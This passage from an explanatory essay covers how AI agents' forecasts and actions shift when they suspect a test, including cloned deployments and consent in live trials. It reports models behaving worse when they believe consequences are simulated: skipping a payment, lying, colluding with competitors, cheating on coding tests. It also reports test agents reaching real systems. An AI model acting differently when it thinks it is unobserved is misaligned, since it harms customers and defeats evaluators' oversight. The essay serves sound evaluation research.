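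Suspicion can also create a false treatment effect. Suppose the evaluator asks about two offers in separate copies of the conversation, and one offer is so odd that it looks like part of a test. A simulated counterparty would accept either offer 90% of the time and a real one would accept either 50% of the time, so the choice of offer has no effect. Suppose the model uses these rates but assigns a probability of 0.8 to the counterparty being simulated when given the odd offer, and 0.4 when given the ordinary one. Its forecasts of acceptance are then 0.82 and 0.66. The 16-point difference comes entirely from the change in the probability it assigns to the counterparty being simulated.

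As with simulated customers, the evaluator can fix this by asking for separate forecasts for this counterparty and for a person. She can first ask for the model's overall forecast without mentioning simulation. She can then tell a fresh copy of the model that the counterparty is a language model, and ask how likely the counterparty is to accept and how likely a person in the same position would be to accept. The model in the example should answer 0.9 and 0.5.

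She can also ask the model what probability it assigned to the counterparty being simulated. An answer of 0.8 would be consistent with its other answers, because together they imply the original forecast of 0.82. If the answers are inconsistent, she shouldn't assume that suspicion explains the difference between the model's forecast and the human rate.

### When suspicion changes what the model does

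Awareness of a test can change a model's actions as well as its forecasts. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 reasoned during a run that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Andon Labs' founders also told Latent Space that a model behaved worse when they added a statement that it was in a simulation and its actions affected nobody, but they gave no figures.

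This affects any forecast that depends on the model's later moves. Suppose a model running a shop promises a customer a refund and forecasts whether she will buy again. Customers return 50 percent of the time if they get the refund and 10 percent of the time if they don't. If the model keeps its promise 60 percent of the time in the sandbox and 95 percent of the time with people, the return rate is 34 percent in the sandbox and 48 percent in the real shop. The simulated customers in this example already behave exactly like real ones, so making them more realistic wouldn't remove the difference.

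Fable 5 lied and colluded with competitors, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to get it to. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* speculates that the model's limits depended on how easily someone could detect an action rather than on how much harm it would do, but cautions against reading too much into one evaluation.

Making a test more realistic doesn't always change behaviour either. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) studied tests of whether models cheat on coding tasks. The researchers gave the model conducting the tests real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Their measure of how hard it is to distinguish a test from real use rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, but the rate of cheating didn't change significantly. This could mean that suspicion had little effect on cheating, or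 that the tests were still too easy to recognise. The tests also involved only coding tasks, with no customer to deceive.

Another reason for a model not to dismiss simulated consequences is that its behaviour, even in a sealed sandbox, can affect whether developers release it, what they let it do, and how they train its successors. If it predicts the customer's reply correctly but ignores these effects, its forecast of its action's effects is incomplete.

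### Starting from a real history

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real use. OpenAI takes conversations from its deployed products and has a new model write the responses. It notes that traditional evaluations, particularly those built from synthetic data, may contain obvious signs that they are tests.

Andon Labs copies a whole business by saving the agent's history from a real deployment and cloning its environment, then simulates everything that happens afterwards. Petersson reports that models in this setup show much less sign of suspecting a simulation, especially in the first few turns. In a demonstration, a cloned agent said it was running a real store. This is only weak evidence of what the model believed, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

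The method lets the team repeat an event that happened once. Gemini, running one of Andon Labs' radio stations, had played a marching song associated with the Nazis at a listener's request. The team replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90 percent of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it. With only 25 trials per model, zero plays is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 percent.

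Cloning solves only part of the problem for intervention forecasts. The history is real, so the model has less reason to suspect a test, but a simulator still writes the customer's next reply. With the acceptance rates above, a forecast of 0.9 will therefore score better in the clone than a forecast of 0.5, which is the true rate for people.

### Consent and harm

Testing with real customers avoids this problem but can cause them losses. Random choice with weights works only if every action has some chance of being taken, and some actions shouldn't be tried on people just to score a forecast. Suppose the van seller could falsely claim that another buyer is waiting. The evaluator can test that message on simulated buyers and leave it out of the human trial, but then she has no reliable measure of how people would respond to it.

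Asking for consent can change the result too. People who know a model will try several ways to persuade them may refuse offers they would normally accept, or play along to see what happens, as Anthropic's staff did. The evaluator can describe the range of possible offers beforehand without revealing which one each participant will get. Afterwards she can explain the test and let people cancel their purchases.

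A test may also reach people who never agreed to take part. In 2026 some test environments reached real systems. Four of these cases were cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic investigated, in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. Ordinary business can also involve outsiders. When a customer pretended to have a million dollars to spend, one of Andon Labs' vending agents drafted an email to MIT about licensing algorithms for the customer, and a human reviewer stopped the email. Andon Labs also reads almost all of its agents' conversations with customers, which helps catch mistakes, but customers should know that someone is reading.

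An experiment can do more harm to people who work for the system than to its customers. The agents running the San Francisco shop and the Stockholm café advertised jobs, interviewed candidates by phone and hired staff. Randomly varying an employee's hours could cost her part of her wages, whereas a customer might lose 50 cents from a varied discount. It would be much safer to start with small discounts on ordinary goods and offer a refund to anyone who regrets buying.
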